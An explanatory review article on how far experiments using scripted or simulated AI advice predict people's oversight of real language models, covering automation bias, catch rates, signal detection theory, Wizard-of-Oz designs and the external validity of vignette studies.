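# How well experiments with scripted AI predict human oversight of real language models

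## How researchers study people who oversee AI

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems. Psychologists and computer scientists study it in experiments where they give people a task, supply advice that comes or seems to come from an AI, and record what people do when the advice is bad. Many of these experiments use no working AI. Instead, the researchers write the advice themselves, describe an imaginary system on paper, or have a colleague play the machine from another room. What participants see in each kind of experiment partly determines whether the results hold for people who oversee real language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

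In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people in the United States to make five choices between two SUVs for a delivery business, looking each time for the most cargo space for the length of the car. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. The fifth choice included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which had more cargo space than the other car with the rear seats folded down, the measure the instructions specified. The tool tended to give the figure for the seats up, which made the 4Runner look smaller than the other car. The tool's users chose about as well as people with the search engine when its information was reliable, but many of them accepted the information when it was wrong.

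The person reading that answer is overseeing AI on a small scale. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The paper measures the success of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person rejects bad outputs and accepts good ones so reliably that the pair does better than either alone. The paper also includes slower kinds of oversight, such as a designer who watches a model's accuracy drift over many tasks and then retrains it. Experiments with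 scripted AI have little to do with these slower kinds, because they concern one person and one output at a time.

Trust and reliance are easily confused. Trust is the attitude that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, specifically whether the person adopts the system's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure the two, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have to use a system they distrust. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

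A buyer who picks the wrong car after reading a wrong figure from an AI might have picked it anyway, which makes overreliance hard to score. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's advice and had a chance to revise. In many of the newer papers, researchers isolate the effect of the advice by scoring only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice was correct, but not both. In ordinary use, though, people probably rarely commit to an answer before they ask a chatbot.

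### Automation bias and the two error rates

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues that describes the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction, as the SUV buyer did. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, a lawyer might skip a problematic clause because the contract-checking software raised no warning.

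In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistakes, students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

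The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Whether a fallible aid does net harm therefore depends partly on error prevalence, the share of its outputs that are wrong, which the researcher sets in an experiment like this one.

Two further rates describe the person doing the checking. The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the overseer notices and rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Neither means much alone, since someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that counts only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". That paper, like Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treats checking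 as a problem in signal detection theory, a body of mathematics for decisions about whether a signal is present in noise. The theory separates two quantities:

- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), which measures how well a person tells errors from correct outputs;
- criterion, *c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)], which measures how readily a person rejects anything at all.

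Here *z* converts a proportion to the matching point on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct answers. Their sensitivity is about 1.7 and their criterion is 0. A second reviewer catches 95 per cent of errors but wrongly rejects 48 per cent of correct answers. Their sensitivity is also about 1.7, but their criterion is about −0.8. The second reviewer catches more errors because they are more willing to reject answers, not because they are better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones.

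When each participant sees only a few errors, individual catch rates of 0 or 100 per cent are common, and *z* is infinite at those rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds one half to the number of errors caught and one to the number of errors shown. With a single error, as in the 4Runner task, a catch then counts as 75 per cent and a miss as 25 per cent. The correction keeps *z* finite, but one error per person still gives very little information about that person, which is one reason researchers prefer to plant several.

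### Imagined systems and hidden operators

The simplest way to study oversight without an AI is a vignette study, in which people read about a situation involving AI and say what they think or would do. Skitka used three vignettes, set in an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, to settle a question left open by the simulator. People who follow a computer's wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and given the computer more weight. These explanations are difficult to separate in a working system. The vignettes made both sources of information equally prominent, so a failure to look could no longer explain the choice. However, a vignette cannot reproduce the joystick, the moving target and the other demands that keep people from looking at the gauges.

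In a Wizard-of-Oz study, people believe they are using a working system, while a hidden person or a prepared script runs it. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the term around 1980 as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, where a curtain hid the experimenter from the participant. Kelley credits earlier studies in the same laboratory that also put an experimenter between user and machine.

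The purpose then was to build software. Kelley's 1984 paper, *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, described a calendar program that took appointments in ordinary English. At first the experimenter simulated all of the program's language processing. Kelley then wrote a rough language processor from the sentences people had typed, and 15 more people used it while the experimenter secretly intercepted messages and repaired the program's mistakes. After each session Kelley extended the program's dictionaries, and the experimenter intervened less and less often. Finally, six new users worked with the program with no experimenter intervening, and it handled between 86 and 97 per cent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts.

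Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether people shift their moral judgements towards an AI's. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Two groups heard answers from what the researchers presented as an autonomous AI system. The answers were recorded messages in a synthetic robotic voice, which a confederate (an assistant who knew about the deception) played in a fixed order. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of ethical justification. A fourth group joined a video call with six confederates who all gave the same prepared answer. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the AI or the confederates chose an option that went against common moral opinion. The researchers told participants about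 the deception afterwards.

The AI that gave reasons moved people about as much as the unanimous humans did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none. The comparison was clean because recordings ensured that every participant in a group heard the same words at the same point. At least some participants seem to have believed the AI was real. One, puzzled by its answers, guessed in an interview that it had "not been fully trained yet". The experiment measured influence but could not measure overreliance or a catch rate, because a moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer. The result also depends on whether one counts the answers participants spoke aloud or the ones they then entered on a private form. In the video-call group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed sharply from the written ones, compared with under 3 per cent in either AI group.

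Researchers use this kind of deception because people adjust their language to the listener and so talk differently to a machine than to a person, as de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) explain in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. They also doubted that a live wizard could still fool anyone in 2020, given how long a human takes to read a request and act on it. Recordings remove the delay but can't respond to what the participant says. The paper uses the usual term for the underlying concern, ecological validity, which is the degree to which findings generalise to naturally occurring situations.

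### Four kinds of design

Two features of these set-ups matter more than whether they are labelled "real" or "simulated". The first is whether the words a participant sees are fixed beforehand or composed live. The second is whether the errors are planted, meaning that the experimenter wrote, chose or asked for them, or natural, meaning that a model made them unprompted while doing the task. Combining these features gives four designs.

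| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Words fixed in advance** | Fully scripted AI: the researchers write the answers, mistakes included | Replayed output: everyone sees the same recorded answers from a genuine model |
| **Words composed live** | Steered model: a working model converses freely but has orders to defend a given answer or make a given error | Live model: a working model answers in real time and makes its own mistakes |

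Skitka's flight aid and the recorded voice in the conformity experiment belong in the first cell. The SUV search tool was a live model that produced its own mistake, but Spatharioti and colleagues put the 4Runner in the last task because they knew the tool tended to get it wrong. The tool also had a hidden instruction restricting it to questions about vehicles and arithmetic. This did not make it a steered model, because the instruction did not tell it to make mistakes. It would have been a steered model if the researchers had instructed it to insist that the 4Runner was the smaller car. It could then have answered each objection with a new reply while defending an error they had picked.

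Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used two of the designs in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the first study, 16 people thought aloud while using live ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could send as many messages as they liked. Their comments drew the researchers' attention to three features of the answers: explanations, links to sources, and explanations that contradicted themselves. The second study came close to replayed output. The researchers prepared answers with ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity, and showed them to 308 people as the work of an invented model, "Theta". They controlled whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or with sources. Participants saw one response per question and could not reply.

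This control preserved some of what the models had produced. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained inconsistent statements, and participants relied less on those answers. A researcher writing wrong answers by hand might well have made all 12 explanations consistent, removing a clue that sometimes accompanies a model's own errors.

The table leaves out two methods, vignettes and improvised wizard sessions. A vignette describes a system to participants instead of having them use one. In an improvised session, a human wizard makes up the system's words live, as Kelley did in the early calendar sessions, so any mistakes are a person's. A wizard who only plays recordings is delivering a full script. The term "scripted AI" covers any supposed AI whose outputs, or at least whose errors, the experimenter fixed in advance. This includes full scripts and steered models. Replayed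 output is a mixed case because its words are fixed but a real model made the mistakes.

### How common scripting is

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 80 papers, most of them from 2018 to 2021, in which people made decisions with AI help. They list 11 that used the Wizard-of-Oz method in place of an actual model. This method saves researchers from having to build a system and lets them set its accuracy, choose which types of error it makes, or vary the style of its explanations while keeping everything else the same. Lai and colleagues warn that realistic simulations are hard to design because model behaviour is complex, and that unrealistic ones can make results less valid and less likely to apply outside the experiment.

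Raees and Papangelis count 15 actual systems and 7 simulated ones in the more recent set of 22 papers on appropriate reliance. They accept simulation as an established research strategy but doubt that it fully reproduces a realistic AI or the way people behave with one. They also have reservations about the participants in both kinds of study, because 20 of the 22 papers recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks outside their experience.

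These counts are limited evidence about language models because most of the "actual" systems were classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as genuine or fake hotel reviews, or borrowers who will or won't repay. In Lai and colleagues' survey, simple statistical models outnumbered deep neural networks. If researchers choose the cases in advance, they can also compute a classifier's short verdicts in advance, which makes the design closer to replayed output than to live conversation. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often produces text with no single correct version to score it against, and that measures of reliance on such output remain badly underdeveloped. The two reviews also don't show how common scripting is in AI research as a whole. Raees and Papangelis included only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, so they would not have counted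 a vignette study that asked only about trust.

### Reading the sizes of effects

Studies in these cells report results in different units. When two studies report rates, the simplest way to compare them is in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Skitka's students missed about 41 per cent of the critical events with the aid and 3 per cent without it, a difference of 38 percentage points.

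When the scales differ, researchers use a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores within the groups. The most common version is Cohen's *d*; Hedges' *g* adds a small correction for small samples. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the conformity experiment, the groups that heard the AI with and without reasons differed by about 0.3, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.37. Venerina and colleagues report this difference as a *d* of 0.80. The *d* between the AI with reasons and the human majority was 0.22, too small for a study of that size to distinguish from chance. Skitka's 38-point difference gives a *d* of about 1.5.

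Because *d* divides the difference between groups by the spread of scores, it also depends on how much people's experiences vary. Scores tend to vary less with a script, which shows everyone the same answers, than with a live model that tells each person something different. The scripted study can therefore have a larger *d* even if the script and the live model changed people's scores by the same number of percentage points.

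## From a scripted result to a real model: the argument and its premises

Suppose researchers write an imaginary AI's answers, including some mistakes, and people catch 40 per cent of the mistakes. They catch 50 per cent when a warning appears above each answer, and 60 per cent when each answer comes with links to sources. A company whose staff check a live model's output might make four predictions from these results: warnings will help (direction), they will add 10 percentage points (size), links will help more than warnings (ranking), and staff who get links will catch 60 per cent of the model's errors (absolute catch rate). The table compares the script with four live models, all with invented figures.

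| | No help | Warning | Links | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 40% | 50% | 60% | |
| Model A | 20% | 22% | 21% | Direction |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 25% | Direction, and the size of the warning's effect |
| Model C | 20% | 30% | 40% | Direction, both sizes and the ranking |
| Model D | 20% | 25% | 30% | Direction and ranking, but neither size |

A prediction about direction requires only that the warning help in both settings. It does help on Model A, although the benefit is a fifth as large as with the scripted AI. A prediction about size also requires the benefit to be equal in both settings, as it is for the warning on Model B. A ranking compares two interventions, so getting the size right for one is not enough. On Model B, the links lose most of their benefit and become less effective than the warning. But a ranking can hold even when the sizes change, as it does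 on Model D, where every benefit halves. A prediction about the absolute catch rate requires the baseline catch rate to match as well as the benefits. Model C reproduces both benefits exactly, but a company that expected its staff to catch 60 per cent of errors would find that they caught 40 per cent.

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, use a framework from Falk and Heckman to explain why the direction of an effect can carry over from the laboratory when its size does not. An outcome depends on all its causes, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ). An experiment varies one of them, here the warning, and holds the others at their laboratory levels. For the size of the effect to carry over, *f* must be linear in *X*₁ and separable in *X*₁, meaning that the warning's contribution doesn't depend on the other causes. For the direction to carry over, *Y*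 must move only one way as *X*₁ rises, and the other causes must not reverse the relationship. Linearity matters little when a warning is either present or absent. Separability is hard to satisfy for a catch rate because the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a warning that adds 10 points for people who catch 40 per cent of errors cannot add 10 for people who already catch 95.

Kessler and Vesterlund were commenting on a dispute among economists. Levitt and List had named five ways laboratories differ from real markets: scrutiny, anonymity, context, stakes and participants. They still accepted that the direction of laboratory findings would probably generalise. For example, in auction experiments with students, more bidders raised the seller's revenue, and public information about the item's value lowered it. Kessler and Vesterlund expect these effects to have the same direction among oil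 company executives, but not the same size.

Even the direction of an effect can change between the laboratory and the field. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Greg Mitchell compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses, and in 30 pairs, about 14 per cent, the two results went in opposite directions. Laboratory and field results agreed most in research on workplaces, and most of the reversals came from social psychology. We can't estimate from these comparisons how likely the result of an experiment on language models is to apply outside the laboratory, and Mitchell himself warns against judging external validity so broadly, preferring to judge it "finding by finding, setting by setting".

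### Five premises

The inference from a scripted experiment to a live model needs these premises:

1. Stated attitudes track behaviour. People who say they would double-check an AI do so when they have one.
2. People treat a simulated system as they treat a working one.
3. Fixed wording has the same effect as live exchange.
4. Planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones.
5. Error prevalence, attention and stakes are alike in the experiment and in use.

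If all five premises hold, and the participants resemble the people who will oversee the real model, even the absolute catch rate should be similar. If a premise is false, a prediction about the direction of an effect can still be right, provided the difference between the experiment and real oversight doesn't reverse the effect. Two false premises can also cancel out. For example, planted errors might be easier to catch than a model's own, while participants try less hard than people at work. The predicted catch rate could then be right for one model and badly wrong for the next.

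Different designs need different premises. A vignette study that asks only about trust needs all five premises to support a conclusion about catch rates. A fully scripted study that records what people do can drop the premise about stated attitudes. Replaying recorded model output removes the doubt about planted errors, as long as the researchers don't select recordings for being easy or hard. Using a steered model lets participants interact with it live, but the doubt about planted errors remains. Even a laboratory study with a live model needs the premises about prevalence, attention and stakes. The SUV study, for example, deliberately included a task that its tool tended to get wrong.

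*External validity is more than skin deep*, a 1982 article that draws on laboratory studies of aggression, argues that generalisation depends more on the meaning people give to the setting and their own actions than on mundane realism, the surface resemblance to everyday life. By this reasoning, the premise about simulated systems does not require realistic props, and a crude imitation of a chatbot could be good enough if participants believe in it and care about the answer. A real chatbot could still fall short if they think nothing depends on what they do.

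### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the study that produced it. Egami and Hartman divide the ways it can fail into differences in people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The premise about stated attitudes concerns outcomes, because a questionnaire measures attitudes rather than oversight itself. Simulation, fixed wording and planted errors are features of the treatment, while prevalence and stakes are features of the context. The five premises leave out differences between people because a study with a live model faces them too. For example, online crowd workers may check a medical summary differently from doctors, whether the summary is scripted or written by a live model.

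Differences in attention are hard to classify as differences in people, treatments or outcomes. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), on surveys in which people choose between made-up profiles, argues that effects inside and outside an experiment can differ even when all three are the same. One reason is the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that comes from being in a study. Another is salience, or how strongly a feature stands out. An experiment that asks people to judge whether an answer is correct makes correctness salient, whereas someone drafting a letter with a chatbot may be thinking about tone.

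Researchers can often adjust for a factor that varies within an experiment. If both novices and experts took part, they can estimate the effect for each group and reweight the results to match a particular workplace. They can't do this for a feature that every participant shared. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) illustrate the problem by trying to predict the effect of microcredit, small loans to poor households, in Bosnia and Herzegovina from trials in six other countries. Their model described each country's lending conditions with nine terms, but six countries provide at most five independent comparisons. At least four combinations of the nine coefficients would therefore stay unknown however many borrowers took part, because adding borrowers only makes each country's average more precise.

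Scripted AI raises the same difficulty. Suppose a warning adds 20 points to the catch rate in a fully scripted study but only 8 in a study with a live model. The live study has natural errors and live wording, which together account for the 12-point difference, but the results don't show how much each contributes. However many people took part, nobody can use these results to predict the warning's exact effect on replayed output, which has natural errors but fixed wording.

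Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the two features' contributions add together, and neither can change the effect by more than 10 points, natural errors must account for between 2 and 10 of the lost points. The warning would then add between 10 and 18 points with replayed output. This calculation follows a two-site example from Boyarsky and colleagues, who show that the same evidence can determine the effect in one new setting but not in another. They recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range.

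### The mix of errors

A catch rate is an average over kinds of error. If *w*ₖ is the share of errors that are of kind *k*, and *p*ₖ is the catch rate for that kind, the overall catch rate is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Suppose people catch 80 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones. A researcher who plants equal numbers of each will measure a catch rate of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of a real model's errors are subtle, the same people, checking just as carefully, will catch 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 per cent.

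The mix can also change which interventions appear to work. The next table uses these starting figures and adds three imaginary aids: a checklist of common blunders, the source text alongside the answer, and highlighting that marks suspicious passages but leads people to skim the rest.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Even mix | 90% subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 20% | 50% | 26% |
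| Checklist | 96% | 20% | 58% | 28% |
| Source text | 80% | 30% | 55% | 35% |
| Highlighting | 95% | 15% | 55% | 23% |

With an even mix of errors, all three aids help, and the checklist helps most. When most errors are subtle, the source text helps most and highlighting does harm. These differences result only from the change in the mix.

If the researchers report a catch rate for each kind of error, a company that knows the mix of errors its model makes can partly correct for the difference by recalculating the average. The correction fails if the experiment contained no subtle errors, or if the researchers' subtle errors were easier to catch than the model's. It also assumes that the catch rate for one kind of error doesn't depend on how often the others occur, but a run of obvious mistakes might make people more careful and help them find a subtle one.

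### Ability and willingness

People's catch rate can fall even when they are just as good at telling errors from correct answers. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct answers has a sensitivity of *d′* = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.20) = 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. Another reviewer, who catches 50 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 8.6 per cent of correct answers, has about the same sensitivity, because *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.086) is −1.37. The 20-point gap in their catch rates comes entirely from their criteria, meaning how readily each rejects an answer.

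The calculation can also show that a catch rate means very little. Suppose the people who catch 20 per cent of subtle errors also reject 20 per cent of correct answers. Their sensitivity to subtle errors is zero, because they reject subtly wrong answers exactly as often as correct ones.

The criterion is a threshold on a scale of evidence, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, and a person acts when the evidence passes it. The best place for the threshold depends on the setting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule: reject an answer when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

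β = [Pr(correct) / Pr(wrong)] × [(value of accepting a correct answer + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)].

If half the answers are wrong and missing an error matters as much as rejecting a correct answer, β is 1. An ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.37 would then catch about 75 per cent of errors and wrongly reject about 25 per cent of correct answers. If only one answer in 20 is wrong, β rises to 19, and the same reviewer would catch about 7 per cent of errors and reject almost no correct answers. If, at that lower error rate, missing an error matters 19 times as much as rejecting a correct answer, β returns to 1 and the catch rate to 75 per cent. A scripted study whose error rate or stakes differ from those of ordinary work can therefore give a misleading catch rate even when its errors are realistic.

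Sensitivity is therefore more likely to carry over than the catch rate. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that changing the payoffs in experiments on human perception shifts the criterion but doesn't change the observer's sensory capacity. When people check a page of text, however, higher stakes may also make them look longer or open a source, which raises their sensitivity. Sensitivity will also fall if the live model's errors are subtler than the planted ones.

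*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between losses from following the AI at the wrong rate and losses from following it in the wrong cases. It covers tasks in which people have their own answer before they see the AI's, and defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ. It compares participants' scores with those of an ideal decision-maker, and with those of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the participants did. If the first ideal decision-maker scores 90, the second scores 86 and the participants score 78, the participants lose 4 points by following the AI at the wrong rate and 8 by following it in the wrong cases.

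The usual definition of overreliance mixes the two losses, which Guo and colleagues say leads to an apparent contradiction. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers often attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. Under the new definition, the right amount of reliance depends on how often the AI does better than the person in the given cases. The same behaviour could therefore be overreliance on a script that is wrong half the time but sensible with a model that is rarely wrong.

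### What experimental control provides

An experimenter who writes an error into a script knows where it is. With a live model, someone has to grade each answer afterwards, and the graders may overlook the same subtle mistakes as the participants. If they do, they count those answers as correct, and the measured catch rate is too high. Long answers with several debatable statements make this worse.

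A script also gives every participant the same material, as the recordings of Venerina and colleagues did. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a chatbot experiment with fully scripted dialogues and decisions, so that only the factors under study varied between groups. Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARP* that it is hard to isolate the effect of one design feature with a commercial model, because the company may update the model during a study and its answers vary at random.

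Live conversation also makes causal claims harder to support. A warning might lead people to ask narrower questions, which might draw different errors from the model. If people who saw the warning then catch fewer errors, they may be checking less carefully or facing errors that are harder to spot. A script rules out the second explanation because everyone sees the same errors.

Random variation in the model also adds error to each person's score, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper by a team developing a commercial test of AI skills. If differences between markers are ignored, the paper's formula puts the number of tasks needed for a reliability of 0.8 at four times the ratio of unwanted variance per task to real variance between people. A test therefore needs eight tasks if the unwanted variance from the choice of tasks is twice the variance between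 people, and 12 if the model's randomness adds further unwanted variance equal to the variance between people.

A real model may also make too few errors for an experiment. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, someone would have to read about 500 answers to encounter 10 mistakes. The same team found other obstacles in about 700 simulated runs with a current commercial model. The model corrected every error in drafts that came with the source. On one task, a fault appeared in nine runs out of ten, but in only four out of ten after the team added six facts that didn't affect the human's job. When the team instructed the model to state a falsehood, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have given the experiment away. These refusals are a problem for anyone who plans to use a steered model.

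Scripted partners can sometimes stand in for real ones. The 2015 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, measured collaborative problem solving with scripted computer agents as teammates. The team behind the AI skills test cites two comparisons of such agents with human partners. One used the PISA tasks and found comparable scores. The other was a pilot study that found no significant difference in problem solving but higher collaboration scores with the agents. The substitution worked for problem solving but was doubtful for collaboration, and neither comparison involved people catching an AI's errors.

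Kessler and Vesterlund attribute to Camerer the view that external validity, or whether a laboratory result holds elsewhere, is crucial for experiments meant to guide policy but not for those meant to uncover general principles. They reply that a general principle must still apply in other settings with similar features. Under Camerer's distinction, an experiment can test whether an AI's reasons add to its influence without needing external validity, but the result must hold outside the laboratory if a company uses the measured percentage to decide how many reviewers to hire.

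### What experimental control removes

The main objection to scripted AI is that, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues, scripting would remove the behaviour, including errors, that a person has to handle. Scripted teammates suited PISA because the test assessed the pupil, so any reasonable partner would do. A researcher who plants an error also decides how visible it is, and so partly controls the absolute catch rate. Careful randomisation can show that a warning changed the catch rate for those errors, but not whether a model would make them.

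A fixed script also prevents follow-up questions. In a live conversation, a person who doubts an answer can ask for a source or rephrase the request, and the reply may reveal the error or contain a persuasive defense of it. When a warning changes what people ask, the change complicates the analysis in a laboratory, but it is part of the warning's effect in real use. A study that prevents such changes therefore doesn't estimate the full effect. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* acknowledges that, without open-ended dialogue, the chatbot's conversations were less realistic and may have felt less authentic.

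Some newer designs try to keep part of the control that a scripted experiment provides. Zhu and colleagues' platform, HARP, lets researchers set a live model's instructions, tone and answer length while participants converse with it freely. Their first illustrative study had not begun collecting data when they presented the platform in July 2026. Even so, controlling tone and length would not produce a known number of errors.

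The AI skills test gives every candidate the same version of an unscripted model with the same instructions. In most tasks, the only errors are the model's own. In tasks that test checking, a program inserts errors into the model's draft after it has replied. The inserted errors are claims the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content, both of which earlier studies found common in machine-written summaries. The model still writes everything else and answers in real time, but the catch rate on these tasks depends on how closely the inserted errors resemble the model's own.

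## What people say about trusting AI and what they do with its advice

Vignette studies can predict how people will oversee AI only if stated attitudes correspond to behaviour. Social scientists have tested this for other decisions, such as votes and job interviews, by comparing people's answers about imaginary cases with what they did in real ones.

### Imaginary cases and real decisions

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, they received a leaflet listing the applicant's sex, age, country of origin, education, language skills, years in Switzerland and degree of integration. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes as a benchmark for surveys in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens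 from the same municipalities and gave each ten tasks with invented applicants who varied on the same seven attributes. The main analysis covered people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the real referendums.

Respondents saw the applicants in one of five formats. The simplest was a vignette, a short paragraph about one applicant that closely resembled the official leaflet. The other formats put the attributes in a table, showed two applicants at once, or did both, and in one of them respondents had to choose between the two. For each format, the researchers estimated 21 effects of the attributes on the chance of rejection and compared them with the effects in the real votes. They also used the survey estimates to predict how each real applicant had fared.

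| Survey format | Average error in the 21 effects (percentage points) | Correlation of predictions with real votes | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 0.34 | Impossible |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | 0.29 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 0.29 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 0.26 | 72% |

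The best survey's correlation with the real votes was 0.44, which is better than it looks because even a model fitted directly to those votes reached only 0.58. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants, and no other attribute mattered nearly as much. The survey that used a paired table reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The survey that used a single paragraph showed no statistically detectable penalty, although its format was the most like the leaflet.

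Hainmueller and colleagues think the difference comes from how hard people tried. When people accept every applicant without much thought, the measured effect of every attribute shrinks towards zero, and people did this most often when they read a single paragraph. People who saw two applicants also spent about 60 per cent longer on the task. This fits the argument from aggression research that participants' engagement matters more than a study's surface resemblance to real life. Research on AI may have the same problem, because studies often use a paragraph about one imagined system.

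Even the best format underestimated rejections, predicting that voters would reject about 21 per cent of the real applicants when they had in fact rejected 37 per cent. The results also depended on who took part. When students and staff at a Zurich university completed the forced-choice version, the correlation with the real votes fell to 0.13.

The Swiss comparison shows that two groups weighed the attributes similarly, but not whether each person does what they say. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, followed the same people over time. In May 2022, 1,000 members of a Hungarian survey panel each read 12 descriptions of a research project and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to give it their social media data. About nine months later, the researchers invited them to join a real project of this kind. Of the 769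 who were still on the panel and had the necessary accounts, 62 per cent consented and 21 per cent donated their data.

People who said they were more willing to donate were more likely to do so, but most of those who gave the top score of 10 did not donate. Of that group, 34.7 per cent donated, compared with 7.7 per cent of those who answered 0. The correlation (η) between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so willingness accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in who donated.

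Willingness to donate data and actual donation also had different predictors. People who scored high on openness, a personality trait, were far more likely to say they would donate, but no more likely to do it. Education did not predict willingness, yet the estimated chance of donating rose from under 10 per cent for people with the least schooling to over 30 per cent for graduates. The work involved may be one reason for these differences. Donors had to download archives from Facebook and Google and upload them to a server, and 24 per cent of the sample gave up partway through the upload. Checking a chatbot's answer can involve similar work, such as finding a cited report and reading the relevant page, but participants in a vignette study only say whether they would do it.

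Nine months is a long gap, and the real invitation contained more detail than the vignettes. Forster and Neugebauer (2024) reduced both problems in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants received an invitation to an interview or assessment. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the same employers, asking them to judge nearly identical applicants, each with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. In total, 480 employers completed the survey.

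A Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points but made no difference in the survey. Because employers might hide discrimination, the researchers also varied a less sensitive trait, whether the applicant had started college and dropped out. Having dropped out raised real invitations by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance, and lowered survey invitations by 5 points. The survey results were no closer to the real ones among employers who spent longer on the survey, were less inclined to give socially desirable answers, or took part in both halves of the study.

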